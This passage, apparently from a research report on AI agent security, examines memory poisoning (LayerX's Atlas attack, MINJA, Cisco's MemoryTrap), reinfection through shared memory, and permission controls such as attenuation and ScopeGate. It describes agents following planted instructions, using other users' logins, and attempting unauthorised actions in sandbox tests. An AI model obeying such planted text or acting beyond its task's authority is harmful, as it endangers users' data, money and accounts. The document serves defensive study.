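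A planted memory can also be about permissions. Siu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads in a hostile document that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights to every database, and saves this. When Alice later asks for data, the agent acts as if she had a permission that the real access rules don't grant. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), a help-desk agent looking into a login failure finds a false log entry that calls a user named Bob a verified administrator. The agent gives Bob the role and records this in its memory. If the company later removed the role and reset Bob's password, the note would still describe him as an administrator, and an agent that relied on its notes could treat his next request as an administrator's.

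### An inference that nobody seems to have tested

No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether a planted memory still works after an assistant's credentials are reset. The claim that such memories survive is an inference from where products store them.

None of the most closely related experiments includes a change of credentials. Dash and colleagues check the memory for the planted text and then make a related request in a separate session. *MemPoison* (2026) puts 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation between planting and testing, and reports that the attack stays effective. *MemSecBench* (2026) adds a repair stage, in which the agent compares its memories with authoritative documents, corrects or deletes those it confirms are unsafe, and searches again.

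The inference that memory survives a reset is still strong for services that store it on their own servers. OpenAI tells its business customers that memories are tied to individual accounts, and a user keeps the same account after changing their password. But a test could reveal undocumented behaviour, such as a reset that pauses scheduled tasks.

### What the vendors' instructions cover

OpenAI tells users with a hacked account to delete their API keys, contact support, review the account's activity and log out of all sessions. Its separate advice on suspicious-activity alerts also recommends changing the password and turning on two-factor authentication. The main page on account security doesn't mention memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains at length how to delete memories but doesn't mention passwords or hacked accounts.

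The table shows what this guidance implies for ChatGPT. "Separate step" means that OpenAI describes how to remove the item but doesn't list a credential reset as a way to do it, so the item probably survives a reset. "Not stated" means that the guidance on memory and hacked accounts doesn't cover whether the item survives.

| What may survive | Password change | Sign-out everywhere | API-key rotation | Disconnecting an app | Deleting the account |
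|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Separate step | Separate step | Separate step | Separate step | Not stated |
| Memory summary and past chats | Separate step | Separate step | Separate step | Past chats stay; summary is a separate step | Not stated |
| Custom instructions and instruction files | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scheduled tasks | Separate step | Separate step | Separate step | Separate step | Not stated |
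| Running sub-agents | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Separately issued tokens | API keys are a separate step; others not stated | Leaves out connected apps, third-party sessions and Codex command-line sessions | Old key stops working; others not stated | Access to that app ends; others not stated | Not stated |

The entry on sign-out comes from OpenAI's description of its active sessions page, which covers browsers and OpenAI's own apps. Users who run Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from a command line have to manage that session elsewhere. Anthropic similarly says that logging out of all devices covers the web, mobile and desktop versions of Claude, while users remove Claude Code tokens on a different settings page. Cursor's *Compromised account* tells users of that coding tool to secure the Google, GitHub or email account they sign in with before they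 sign out all sessions.

There is no obvious way that changing a password on a vendor's website would alter a coding agent's instruction files, which are stored in the user's own folders.

Scheduled tasks deserve particular attention after a break-in because they run without a new request from the user. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start at a set time or when something happens in a connected app, and Zapier notes that they run whether or not the user is online. OpenAI's guide for developers shows one that reads Gmail and Google Calendar to prepare meeting notes. An intruder with ten minutes of access to an account could leave such a task behind. Disconnecting Gmail should cut the task off from the mailbox, but the guidance doesn't cover whether the task resumes once the user reconnects.

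The last column is blank because OpenAI's guidance on memory and hacked accounts doesn't discuss account deletion. Its answers about business workspaces show that closing a workspace doesn't necessarily erase the memories in it. Someone who merges a personal account into a business workspace permanently loses the personal workspace, but OpenAI transfers the memories and ChatGPT keeps using them. A planted memory could presumably reach an employer's workspace this way. Deactivating a workspace doesn't delete its members' memories either. Those memories are deleted if the workspace's owner turns off the memory feature, a setting unrelated to credentials.

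### The ChatGPT Atlas finding

In the cases described earlier, an attacker had to get a model to save hostile text or get a user to open a link with a request already filled in. *ChatGPT Tainted Memories* (Paz, 2025) reports an attack that instead used the victim's own sign-in. LayerX, a browser security company, published the report on 27 October, soon after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser.

The attack requires the user to be signed in to ChatGPT, so that the browser holds a session cookie or token. When the user clicks a link to a hostile page, the page makes the browser send a request to ChatGPT. The browser attaches the user's credentials, as it does for any site where the user is signed in. ChatGPT accepts the request as the user's and saves an instruction to the account's memory. The next time the user asks ChatGPT for something, it loads that instruction with the rest of the memory.

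This is a cross-site request forgery, an old weakness in which a website can't distinguish its user's requests from those caused by another page. Attackers have typically used it to change an account's email address or make a purchase. The browser attaches the user's cookie to the forged request, so signing out beforehand would have prevented the attack. Because the attacker never sees the cookie, signing out afterwards doesn't take any access away from them.

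LayerX says the planted instruction also affects every device and browser where the person uses their ChatGPT account, at home and at work. Mynavi News' *AI搭載Webブラウザ「ChatGPT Atlas」に初の脆弱性か* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI keeping memories on its servers until the user deletes them. Michelle Levy, LayerX's head of security research, told The Hacker News (*New ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, 2025) that the exploit was dangerous because it targeted "persistent memory, not just the browser session".

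In LayerX's demonstration, a programmer asked ChatGPT to write a script. Because of the planted memory, ChatGPT added a part that fetched code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT showed a warning, which LayerX calls subtle and easy to miss. LayerX describes the result as remote code execution, but the programmer still had to run the script. Mynavi News points out that LayerX didn't make clear whether a planted memory could attack the user's computer more directly.

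LayerX presented this as the first vulnerability in Atlas, although its report says it affects ChatGPT users in any browser. Mynavi News places the flaw in OpenAI's web service, which seems right given the steps LayerX describes. Atlas may add risk because users are signed in by default and the browser blocked few hostile pages. Of 103 real attacks that LayerX tried, Atlas let through 97, or 94%, compared with 53% for Chrome and 47% for Edge. These figures measure how likely a user is to land on a hostile page, and LayerX gives no rate for how often the forged request then succeeds.

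LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details. Hackread's *‘ChatGPT Tainted Memories’ Exploit Enables Command Injection in Atlas Browser* mentions the report but no reply from OpenAI, and neither The Hacker News nor Mynavi News includes one. There is no known public statement or fix announcement from OpenAI about the flaw, though the company may have fixed it without saying so.

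Only LayerX says that a forged request could write to ChatGPT's memory. Nobody else appears to have reproduced the attack, which would be difficult without the details. The independent researcher Lukasz Olejnik describes it in *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* and considers the risk real, but he doesn't report testing it himself. The closest support is an advisory from Tenable, another security company, about a different attack. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that hostile comments on ordinary websites could plant memories in ChatGPT. ChatGPT used a second model to read web pages, and that model had no access to the user's memories, but Tenable got it to pass instructions back to the first model. Tenable contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and the flaw was still open when the advisory came out.

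Underhill (2025), in *LayerX Exposes Critical Flaw in OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, recommends making users sign in again and clearing cookies regularly. These steps shorten the time in which a forged request can work, but they would not have helped a victim much because they don't remove an instruction already in memory. Underhill doesn't tell readers to check memory for one.

### An example with dates

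Suppose an office manager uses an assistant connected to her email. On 2 March, she asks it to summarise a supplier's document. Hidden text in the document claims that her company sends a copy of every signed contract to an outside archive. The assistant saves this as a company rule and shows her a correct summary.

On 16 March, she gets an alert about a sign-in from a country she has never visited. Someone has found her password in a leak from another website. She changes the password, turns on two-factor authentication, logs out every device, rotates her API key and disconnects her email. Half an hour later the stranger is locked out. She then signs in again and reconnects her email, and the assistant receives a new access token.

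On 23 March, she asks the assistant to send a signed contract to a client. The request causes the assistant to retrieve the rule about contracts, so it sends one copy to the client and another to the attacker, using the token it received on 16 March.

The reset dealt with the person who signed in with the leaked password but had no effect on the person who wrote the supplier's document, and the two may not know each other. The email log for 23 March would also look normal, because it would show the right account and a valid token issued after the reset.

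She could have avoided the harm on 23 March by deleting the rule, because the assistant would then have had no reason to send the second copy. Leaving her email disconnected would also have stopped the assistant from sending anything, but the rule would have stayed in memory, and the assistant could have followed it once she reconnected her email.

### Several places to clean

Removing the rule may take more than one deletion. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory created from it. Deleting the memory also leaves the text in past chats. If the user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. To remove a remembered fact, OpenAI advises deleting the saved memory and the original chat, then removing the fact from every other source where it appears, including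 the memory summary, files and connected apps.

Suppose the false rule has reached four of these stores, and the owner has a 90% chance of cleaning each one completely. If the four attempts are independent, the chance that at least one store stays poisoned is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 1 − 0.6561 ≈ 0.34

or 34%. To get the chance of complete success up to 95%, the owner would need to clean each store with a probability of about 98.7%.

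Treating the owner's failures to spot poisoned content as independent is a simplification. The chance that some of it remains could be as low as 10% if the same wording fools the owner everywhere, so that the failures happen together, and rises to 40% if they never coincide.

The 90% is also only an illustration, and it is far too high for some memories. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, describes a test with 30 hostile entries of five kinds. One kind placed an instruction inside an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source. No automatic method except wiping the store removed any of these entries, because deleting the instruction would also have deleted the true fact. If one of the four stores holds an entry like that and the owner relies on one of the methods that failed, the chance that some poison remains is close to 100%, however well the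 other three stores are cleaned.

### When a reset does help

A reset works against anyone relying on an old credential. Hacktron's *Pwning OpenAI Atlas Through Exposed Browser Internals* describes a different flaw in Atlas that let a hostile page watch where the user went and capture the codes that websites issue during OAuth sign-in. Hacktron used one of these codes to get into a victim's GitHub repositories. A victim of this attack should revoke the access the attacker gained.

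Many stolen credentials keep working for years, so leaving one active is rarely safe. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked in January 2026, according to *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, an article GitGuardian wrote and Help Net Security published.

A password reset also removes an attacker who is still signed in. Current sessions end within 30 minutes of the change, according to OpenAI's advice on unrecognised activity. OpenAI warns that turning on multi-factor authentication doesn't cancel existing logins, so the user has to reset the password first.

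The Help Net Security article describes an intrusion, disclosed by Microsoft, in which an AI agent searched public code for leaked secrets, found one that worked and started pulling data from a company's store of keys five minutes after the search began. For this reason, GitGuardian advises owners to look for anything the exposed identity created before they shut it out, especially new keys, accounts and role assignments, which would remain in place after the original key was rotated.

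The third benefit, which the office manager missed, is that revoking access to a tool stops a poisoned assistant from using it until the owner restores access. An assistant with a planted memory about forwarding contracts can't act on it without a way to send them, so the owner has time to read through what the assistant has saved. The order of the remaining clean-up is a matter for incident response.

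### Sub-agents that keep running

A reset also has to cover work already under way, including sub-agents, each of which may have its own credential. An orphaned sub-agent keeps running after the session or agent that started it has ended. Logging the user out closes the session but may leave the sub-agent with a valid token and tasks to do.

How long a sub-agent can keep acting after a reset depends partly on how services check tokens. Some services check each token with the issuer on every request, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. Others check only that the token has a valid signature and has not expired. Suppose a sub-agent receives a one-hour token for a service of the second kind at 9:50, and the owner resets all credentials at 10:00. The service will still accept the token until 10:50, so a sub-agent that makes one request every ten seconds could make 300 requests after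 the reset.

Cancelling the token doesn't necessarily stop the sub-agent. It keeps whatever it has already read and may have other tools that don't depend on the cancelled token. It may also be able to hand its task to another agent whose credentials still work. If it saves a summary when it finishes, it can put a planted instruction back into a memory that the owner has just cleaned.

Revocation has to interrupt the task itself. The host needs a record of which agent started which, so it can find every descendant of the compromised session. It should first stop them from starting new agents, or a sub-agent could create another while the host works through the list. It can then cancel their tokens, end their processes and discard pending requests and memory writes. Checking authority before each tool call, instead of once at the start of a task, would catch a sub-agent missing from the record.

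Interrupting an agent can leave a task half-finished. A payment agent may have debited one account without crediting another, so someone has to find out which steps finished before the work resumes. For most tasks, this is a smaller problem than letting a compromised agent continue.

The owner can't do any of this for agents it doesn't control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems where one organisation governs every agent from those where several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. In the second kind, no single organisation controls all the agents. A company that has handed a task to a supplier's agent can refuse that agent's later requests, but it has to ask the supplier to stop the task.

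## How a poisoned memory passes between agents and users

Agents that work for the same company often share a memory so each can use what the others have learned. If one agent saves a planted instruction, any agent that loads it may follow it, including agents with much more authority than the one that saved it. This combines memory poisoning with cross-agent privilege escalation.

### Escalation without a message

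Suppose the company with the triage, records and mail agents stops them from calling one another but gives them a shared store of notes. A stranger sends a support ticket that falsely claims a supplier has changed its bank account, and the triage agent saves the claim as a note. Three weeks later, an employee asks the records agent to renew the supplier's contract. The records agent finds the note and writes the stranger's account number into the contract.

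Neither the stranger nor the triage agent had the right to edit contracts, but the records agent did. The condition for escalation by request therefore holds, even though no request passed between the agents. Blocking the calls cut the triage agent's reach from seven permissions to three, but its notes can still influence how the other agents use all seven. The store can also carry data, so if the records agent saved payroll details in a note, the mail agent could later send them out of the company.

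The identity checks described earlier don't catch this, because the employee is allowed to edit contracts. Making each agent run under the identity of the agent that called it doesn't help either, because only the employee called the records agent.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, write the order of events as

W(f, t_w) ≺ R(f, t_r) ≺ A(t_a)

where ≺ means "comes before". An agent writes text influenced by an attacker to a file or store, f, at time t_w. At t_r, software loads it into an agent's context, and at t_a that agent takes a high-risk action. The gaps between these times can be any length. Besides memories, f can be a cached summary, a list of scheduled tasks or a shared message log. Zha and Wang found 31 such places in three open-source agent frameworks. They also report privilege escalation between agents, but they withhold the frameworks' names while disclosure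 continues, so outsiders can't yet check the result.

### Planting records for another user

The attacker can also be an ordinary user of the same service. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced such an attack, MINJA, which works on agents that keep one memory bank for all their users. When a question arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar past questions and uses its earlier reasoning about them as an example.

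An attacker might want questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks normal questions about A but adds a false explanation of why the agent should look at B's records. The agent follows the explanation and saves the question and its reasoning in its memory bank. Over several queries, the attacker shortens the explanation until the bank holds ordinary questions about A paired with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and follows their example. The attacker never needs direct access to the memory bank or to the doctor's question.

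Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, shopping and general questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries planted the intended reasoning (injection success), and the agents repeated it for 76.8% of later questions about the victim (attack success). TechRadar reports injection success above 95% and attack success above 70%. All six combinations of agent, model and dataset exceeded 95% for injection, but only three exceeded 70% for attack success, which ranged from 57.0% for patients in the MIMIC-III hospital database to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

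These memory banks were small, and none of the other users' queries mentioned the victim. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of those queries from 25 to 100, attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% for the shopping agent and a second health dataset.

In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, questioned whether such conditions were realistic. They attacked a health-records agent that used one memory for all hospital staff. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When it already held six correct records, two of them about the victim, the success rates fell to 7% and 0%. They rose again to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records for each question instead of three. The six correct records and four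 attack queries add up to ten, so the agent was probably retrieving almost everything in its memory.

Sunil and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that a real hospital's millions of records would make the attack very difficult. They tested one pair of patients and one question, with two or four attack queries, whereas Dong and colleagues used 15 for each health-record pair. Their agent also compared questions by spelling, which favoured records that mentioned only the victim's number. The total number of records probably matters less than how many correct ones concern the same patient. A newly admitted patient may have very few such records, even in a huge hospital.

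### Why agents believe a shared record

A false claim can become more persuasive once it is part of a team's memory. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this with teams of three agents that debated multiple-choice questions. After each correct answer, the software saved the whole discussion and later showed the agents similar discussions as examples of past success. One agent, which worked for the attacker, helped answer early questions correctly but added a false claim about a later one. For comparison, Ahn and Chang had it make the same claim directly in the later debate.

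The table gives the percentage of questions on which the team switched from the correct answer to the attacker's, using GPT-5.4 nano.

| Type of question | Claim made directly | Stored claim, attacker absent | Stored claim, attacker present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 3.6 | 22.9 | 32.5 |
| Common misconceptions | 18.1 | 60.2 | 79.5 |
| Medicine | 11.9 | 49.3 | 79.1 |

In one medical case, an agent recognised the evidence for the correct answer but chose the attacker's answer because stored guidance recommended it. The guidance came from a discussion that was in memory because the team had answered a different question correctly, but that correct answer was no reason to believe the false claim.

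The effect depends on the memory software. With G-Memory, a more selective system, the stored claim alone worked on only 10–18% of questions. On questions about common misconceptions, it worked less often than the direct claim (13.9% against 25.3%). The attacker knew the later question in advance, and the agents had no tools and all had the same privileges. The experiment therefore measures how persuasive a stored claim is, but not whether it can lead to a privileged action.

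### Another user's login

Shared memory can also cause trouble without an attacker, as Yang, Li and colleagues argue in *No Attacker Needed* (2026). For example, it can give an agent another user's credentials. Liu and colleagues (*Whose Credential Is It?*, 2026) put 763 past logins from 99 simulated users into one store. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes the agent retrieved included another user's login.

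Agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek's model acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in three of 60 with another. Misuse became common only when So and colleagues removed the user's own login and presented a single login belonging to someone else as the user's. Seven models then used it in 28–33 of 35 runs each. Naming the owner in every note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one across the paired tests that varied only this.

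An agent that uses the wrong login is a confused deputy, even though nobody deliberately tricked it. After a credential reset, an agent could save the new login to the same store, where other users' agents could retrieve it too.

### MemoryTrap

A poisoned memory can also spread across one person's projects. Cisco, which sells security products, demonstrated this on Claude Code with an attack it calls MemoryTrap. A programmer asked Claude Code to set up a project from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install the software packages the project needed, and the programmer agreed. The installation ran the attacker's code, which Cisco acknowledges is an old method of gaining access.

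That code overwrote Claude Code's memory files for every project on the computer. It also changed a global setting so that the attacker's text accompanied every prompt, and it made memory load even if the programmer had switched it off. The changes persisted across projects, sessions and restarts.

Cisco first made Claude Code add a harmless phrase to all its replies. Cisco then planted false security rules and asked where to keep an API key. Claude Code recommended a source file that the programmer would share with the rest of the project, and gave no warning. Advice like this could undo a key rotation, because the programmer might put the new key in the same exposed file.

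Cisco's Idan Habler told Help Net Security that a poisoned memory could also reach other users and sub-agents. Cisco's own article shows the effect on one user's computer but doesn't demonstrate spread to other users or sub-agents. It does suggest that insecure habits could spread to colleagues who use the same tools. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks, published *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, which repeats that the effect persisted across sessions, projects and reboots. Its author took part in Cisco's research, so the post isn't independent confirmation.

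Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code version 2.1.50, which supports Cisco's account of how the memories gained their authority. But Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, so it allows programs running as that user to change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This policy is reasonable, since code running as the user could do plenty of damage without touching Claude Code's memory, but it means such code can still write to the memory files.

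Cisco doesn't say whether it repeated the attack after the change. Moving memories out of the system prompt may help less than it seems, because Zha and Wang found that agents followed planted text more often when it arrived with the user's prompt. However, they tested other frameworks and describe the rates only as "high" and "lower".

### Reinfection after a clean-up

When agents share a memory store, an agent that has been cleaned may not stay clean. Suppose the company discovers the false bank account in the supplier's contract and treats the records agent as compromised. The table tracks the records agent's own memory and the shared store. The triage agent has no memory besides the shared store.

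| Day | What happens | Shared store | Records agent's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The triage agent saves the false note | Poisoned | Clean |
| 22 | The records agent uses the note and saves a summary of the job | Poisoned | Poisoned |
| 23 | The company gives the records agent new credentials and clears its memory | Poisoned | Clean |
| 30 | The records agent reads the note again while editing another contract | Poisoned | Poisoned |
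| 31 | The company deletes the note from the store | Clean | Poisoned |
| 35 | The records agent adds a summary of its recent work to the store | Poisoned | Poisoned |

The company cleaned both places, but never at the same time. The clean-up on day 23 failed because the store still held the note, and the one on day 31 failed because the records agent had its own copy. By day 35 the false claim may look more reliable than at first, because it now comes from the agent that manages contracts rather than the one that reads strangers' tickets.

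In the worst case, if either the store or the records agent's memory is poisoned when they exchange text, both are poisoned afterward. The company therefore has to clean both before the agent reads or writes again.

Real exchanges are less reliable, but agents make many of them. If each lookup had an independent 5% chance of reinfecting a clean agent, the chance of reinfection within 20 lookups would be

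1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The new credentials don't affect this calculation, because the records agent needs access to the store to do its job.

As with a single assistant, the claim that a credential reset fails here is an inference, and nobody appears to have tested it. There is evidence that poison can also spread between agents by other routes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that researchers had given harmful goals through their system prompts. With the memory tool disabled, some passed those goals to later agents through shared files. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), poison spread through documents that users exchanged, with help from a service the attacker ran, and reached 60–80% of assistants that had private memories and no direct contact.

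### Private, team-wide and organisation-wide memory

The danger of a shared store depends on who can write to it and what its readers can do. If agent A can write to a store that agents B₁ to Bₙ read, the privilege gap is

gap(A) = (P(B₁) ∪ … ∪ P(Bₙ)) \ P(A)

where P again stands for an agent's permissions and the backslash removes the ones that A already has. The gap contains everything that A's notes might influence but A cannot do itself.

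In the three-agent team, the readers have seven permissions between them and the triage agent has three, so its gap is four. Suppose the company opens the store to the whole organisation, including an IT agent that can create user accounts and change people's roles. The readers now have nine permissions, and the gap grows to six.

| Memory | Who can write | Who can read | Triage agent's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
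| Private | The triage agent | The triage agent | 0 |
| Team-wide | All three agents | All three agents | 4 |
| Organisation-wide | Every agent in the company | Every agent in the company | 6 |

A gap of zero doesn't make private memory safe, since a planted note can still cause an agent to misuse its own permissions. Private memory does prevent an ordinary user from carrying out the MINJA attack, although Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could first take over the victim's account. They cite a ChatGPT setting as evidence that users of real products share saved memories, but this is a poor example because OpenAI tells business customers that memories belong to individual accounts.

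Companies have good reasons to share memory despite the risk. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) reports that agents with pooled experience did better at web navigation, personalised tasks and coding than agents that kept each user's memory separate, on all four models tested. Sharing helped most when an agent had little relevant experience of its own. Other users' preferences sometimes interfered, so the design keeps each user's preferences separate and pools only experience.

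When more agents share a memory store, a single write can reach more of them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that an attacker who poisons a shared knowledge base doesn't have to compromise each agent separately. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites research in which poison spread more easily through shared memory than through independent memories.

Restricting who can read or write shared memories can narrow the gap. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that controls who can read each memory, which limits the permissions a planted note can influence. Restricting who can write to the wider store would keep the triage agent's notes out of it. Both restrictions depend on putting each memory in the right store, and according to *AIM* (2026), no existing benchmark tests how well systems separate private memories from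 shared ones.

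## Limiting what one agent can do through another

A company could prevent escalation by request by stopping its agents from calling one another, but it would lose much of the benefit of having several. Attenuation lets them keep delegating while limiting what each handover can achieve. In terms of sets, the rule is an intersection:

authority = T ∩ P(U) ∩ P(A) ∩ P(B)

Here U, A and B are the sets of actions permitted to the user who started the task, the agent that makes the call, and the agent that acts. T is the set of actions that the task requires. An action may go ahead only if it is in all four sets. Adding another party to this intersection can only take permissions away, whereas an agent's reach was a union, so every agent it could call might add permissions.

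### An invoice and three permission sets

In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an inbox agent to summarise invoices, and a stranger's message gets the inbox agent to request a payment from a finance agent. Suppose the user is an accounts clerk, and the clerk and the two agents have these permissions.

| Permission | Clerk | Inbox agent | Finance agent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
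| Read the invoice inbox | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Look up a supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft a payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send a payment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read payroll | No | No | Yes | No |

The finance agent has four permissions of its own but only two when the inbox agent calls it for the clerk. The payment fails because the inbox agent isn't allowed to send one, although the clerk and the finance agent are. The finance agent can't access payroll either. Summarising invoices requires only reading them and looking up suppliers, so the task also prevents the finance agent from drafting a payment. The stranger can get only a supplier's details from it.

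The rule also blocks legitimate requests. If the clerk asks the inbox agent to pay everything due on Friday, the payments fail for the same reason as the stranger's. She could ask the finance agent directly, which takes the inbox agent out of the chain. The company could instead give the inbox agent permission to send payments, but then only T would protect the company when a malicious invoice arrives.

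The rule also blocks the harmless payroll question described earlier, whether a colleague's expenses have been paid, because the clerk isn't allowed to read payroll. The company can fix this by creating a narrower permission to check a payment's status and granting it to all three. Finer permissions reduce the number of legitimate requests the rule blocks, but someone has to define and maintain them.

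T is the hardest set to write down, because people describe tasks in ordinary language. Surapani and colleagues propose an authorization envelope, a structured record of the operations, objects, recipients, time and number of further handovers a task allows. In one of their examples, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The envelope permits one booking to that destination on that date for up to $1,500, so software can check an $847 charge before it goes through. Ordinary OAuth permissions are much less specific. A permission to send email, for example, doesn't usually specify the recipient or the task. A newer OAuth extension can carry these details, but services have no shared vocabulary for them.

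### Identifying the user and the agent

A service can apply the intersection only if it can identify who is in the chain. Agents therefore need their own identities. Google's adk-bot account, for example, made an automated comment look like a trusted collaborator's. Surapani and colleagues recommend that the company register each agent, recording its owner, its tools, who may use it and whether it may create sub-agents, and review that record whenever the tools change. An agent approved to read a calendar can gain access to email without anyone changing its code.

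The user's identity matters just as much. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of security tests by the company's red team. The most common failure was not controlling who could use an agent. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network, so the calculation left out P(U). NVIDIA recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of whoever is using it. The post gives no counts and recommends one of NVIDIA's own products for isolating agents, but this advice doesn't depend on that product.

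OWASP (2025) lists these failures as ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it released on 10 December with input from more than 100 researchers, companies and other practitioners. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes the category's two central problems as agents that inherit privileges without limits and confused deputies that act for other agents. It also covers attackers who register a fake agent under a trustworthy name. SecureFlag, a security training company, also lists permissions that change partway through a workflow as a problem. The category gives companies a common name for problems they might otherwise handle separately, but it is based on expert judgement and doesn't measure how often the problems occur.

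Once the parties have identities, a token can carry them from one service to the next. An OAuth standard called Token Exchange lets an agent trade its token for a new one that records both the user and the agent acting for them. Recording who is acting for whom doesn't by itself narrow anyone's authority. Two other token designs, macaroons and Biscuit, let any holder add a restriction that nobody can remove, such as a single supplier or an expiry time. The inbox agent could therefore give the finance agent a token that works only for looking up one supplier.

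Such tokens should also be short-lived, so that a stolen copy soon stops working. Some designs tie the token to the program that received it, which makes a copy useless elsewhere. However, Surapani and colleagues point out that tokens expire after a set time, not when the task ends. If an agent finishes a one-minute task with a ten-minute token, the token stays valid for nine minutes after it is needed. NVIDIA advises revoking a token as soon as the task is complete.

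### Where to check, and what to record

A check close to the model has the most information about the task, while a check at the resource is the hardest to bypass. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a stranger's request for the user's salary details, and the agent tries to look them up and email them out.

A check that runs beside the model can inspect the proposed email and its recipient. It can't detect that the idea came from the invitation unless other software passes that information along, and it misses the email if a sub-agent sends it by another route. The email service can stop every message, but it receives only a valid token and an outside address, which are also present in much legitimate email. The software that coordinates the agents has the missing context, namely that the user asked only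 for a summary and that the invitation came from outside.

Surapani and colleagues therefore want checks in several places. In their example, the software refuses both the salary lookup and the email because neither is part of the task and both come from untrusted text, so it doesn't have to recognise the request as malicious. This is a worked example, not an experiment, but it explains why the resource needs information about the user and the task as well as a valid credential.

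The same information lets an investigator trace an action. A useful record links each action to the person who authorised the task, every handover since, the content that influenced the request and the result of each check. The agents must not be able to alter the record, or an attacker who controlled one agent could erase the evidence. Few companies seem to have such records. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their environments.

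Agents can also sign each handover, which makes the chain hard to forge. But as with the signed $10,000 refund, a genuine signature doesn't prove that the person who started the task meant to authorise the action.

### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

Giving each agent the correct list of tools doesn't control how it uses them. An agent that may issue refunds can still issue one to the wrong person, or for a hundred times the right amount. The three toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) don't prevent this by default. They can check that an account number has the right format, but that check would also accept a thief's account number.

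The Stripe toolkit matters most because it handles payments. It lets a company restrict which actions an agent may take and what its key can do. Within those limits, the public code passes on whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic didn't test Stripe's own servers, which may have further checks.

He demonstrated the problem in a mock payment system, where LangChain executed a call from a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate, his own control, blocked the identical call because the new account was not on the merchant's verified list.

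ScopeGate is ordinary software with no model in it. It checks that the operator has approved the tool and that restricted values, such as account numbers, are on the approved lists. For payments, it also checks that the amount is a real number below a ceiling. Actions with lasting effects may need a one-time key so that an agent can't repeat them by accident. ScopeGate refuses any action that fails a check or causes the check itself to crash.

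ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised calls that Mellafe Zuvic designed to get past it, including ones with disguised characters and malformed amounts. An earlier version had accepted an amount that wasn't a number, a flaw he found and fixed during testing. He then had a language model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds, telling the model each time why its last attempt had failed. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls the model made. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed.

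In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show that it rarely refuses them. A control that wrongly refused 20% of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 11% of the time. A real company would also have to update its lists for every new supplier.

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model, at any stage, because text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the policy. This rule makes ScopeGate hard to manipulate, but also makes it hard to limit an agent to a particular task. For example, someone has to turn a request for a cheap flight into a destination and a maximum price, and a model is the obvious tool for that. Without one, an operator can write fixed limits for each tool but can't easily write new ones for each request.

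With better models, fewer bad calls reach such a check. In sandbox tests of 27 models, the 15 flagship models attempted the unauthorised action in 19% of trials on average, compared with 60% for the 12 cheaper ones. These rates count attempts, not successful thefts. Mellafe Zuvic infers that companies are likely to choose the cheaper models for high-volume work.

### Rules about where information has been

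A check on a single call can miss the route the request took. Ji and colleagues showed a search agent getting a lock agent to open a front door. They built a framework called SEAgent that tracks a request's route and uses mandatory access control, in which system-wide rules apply regardless of each agent's own permissions.

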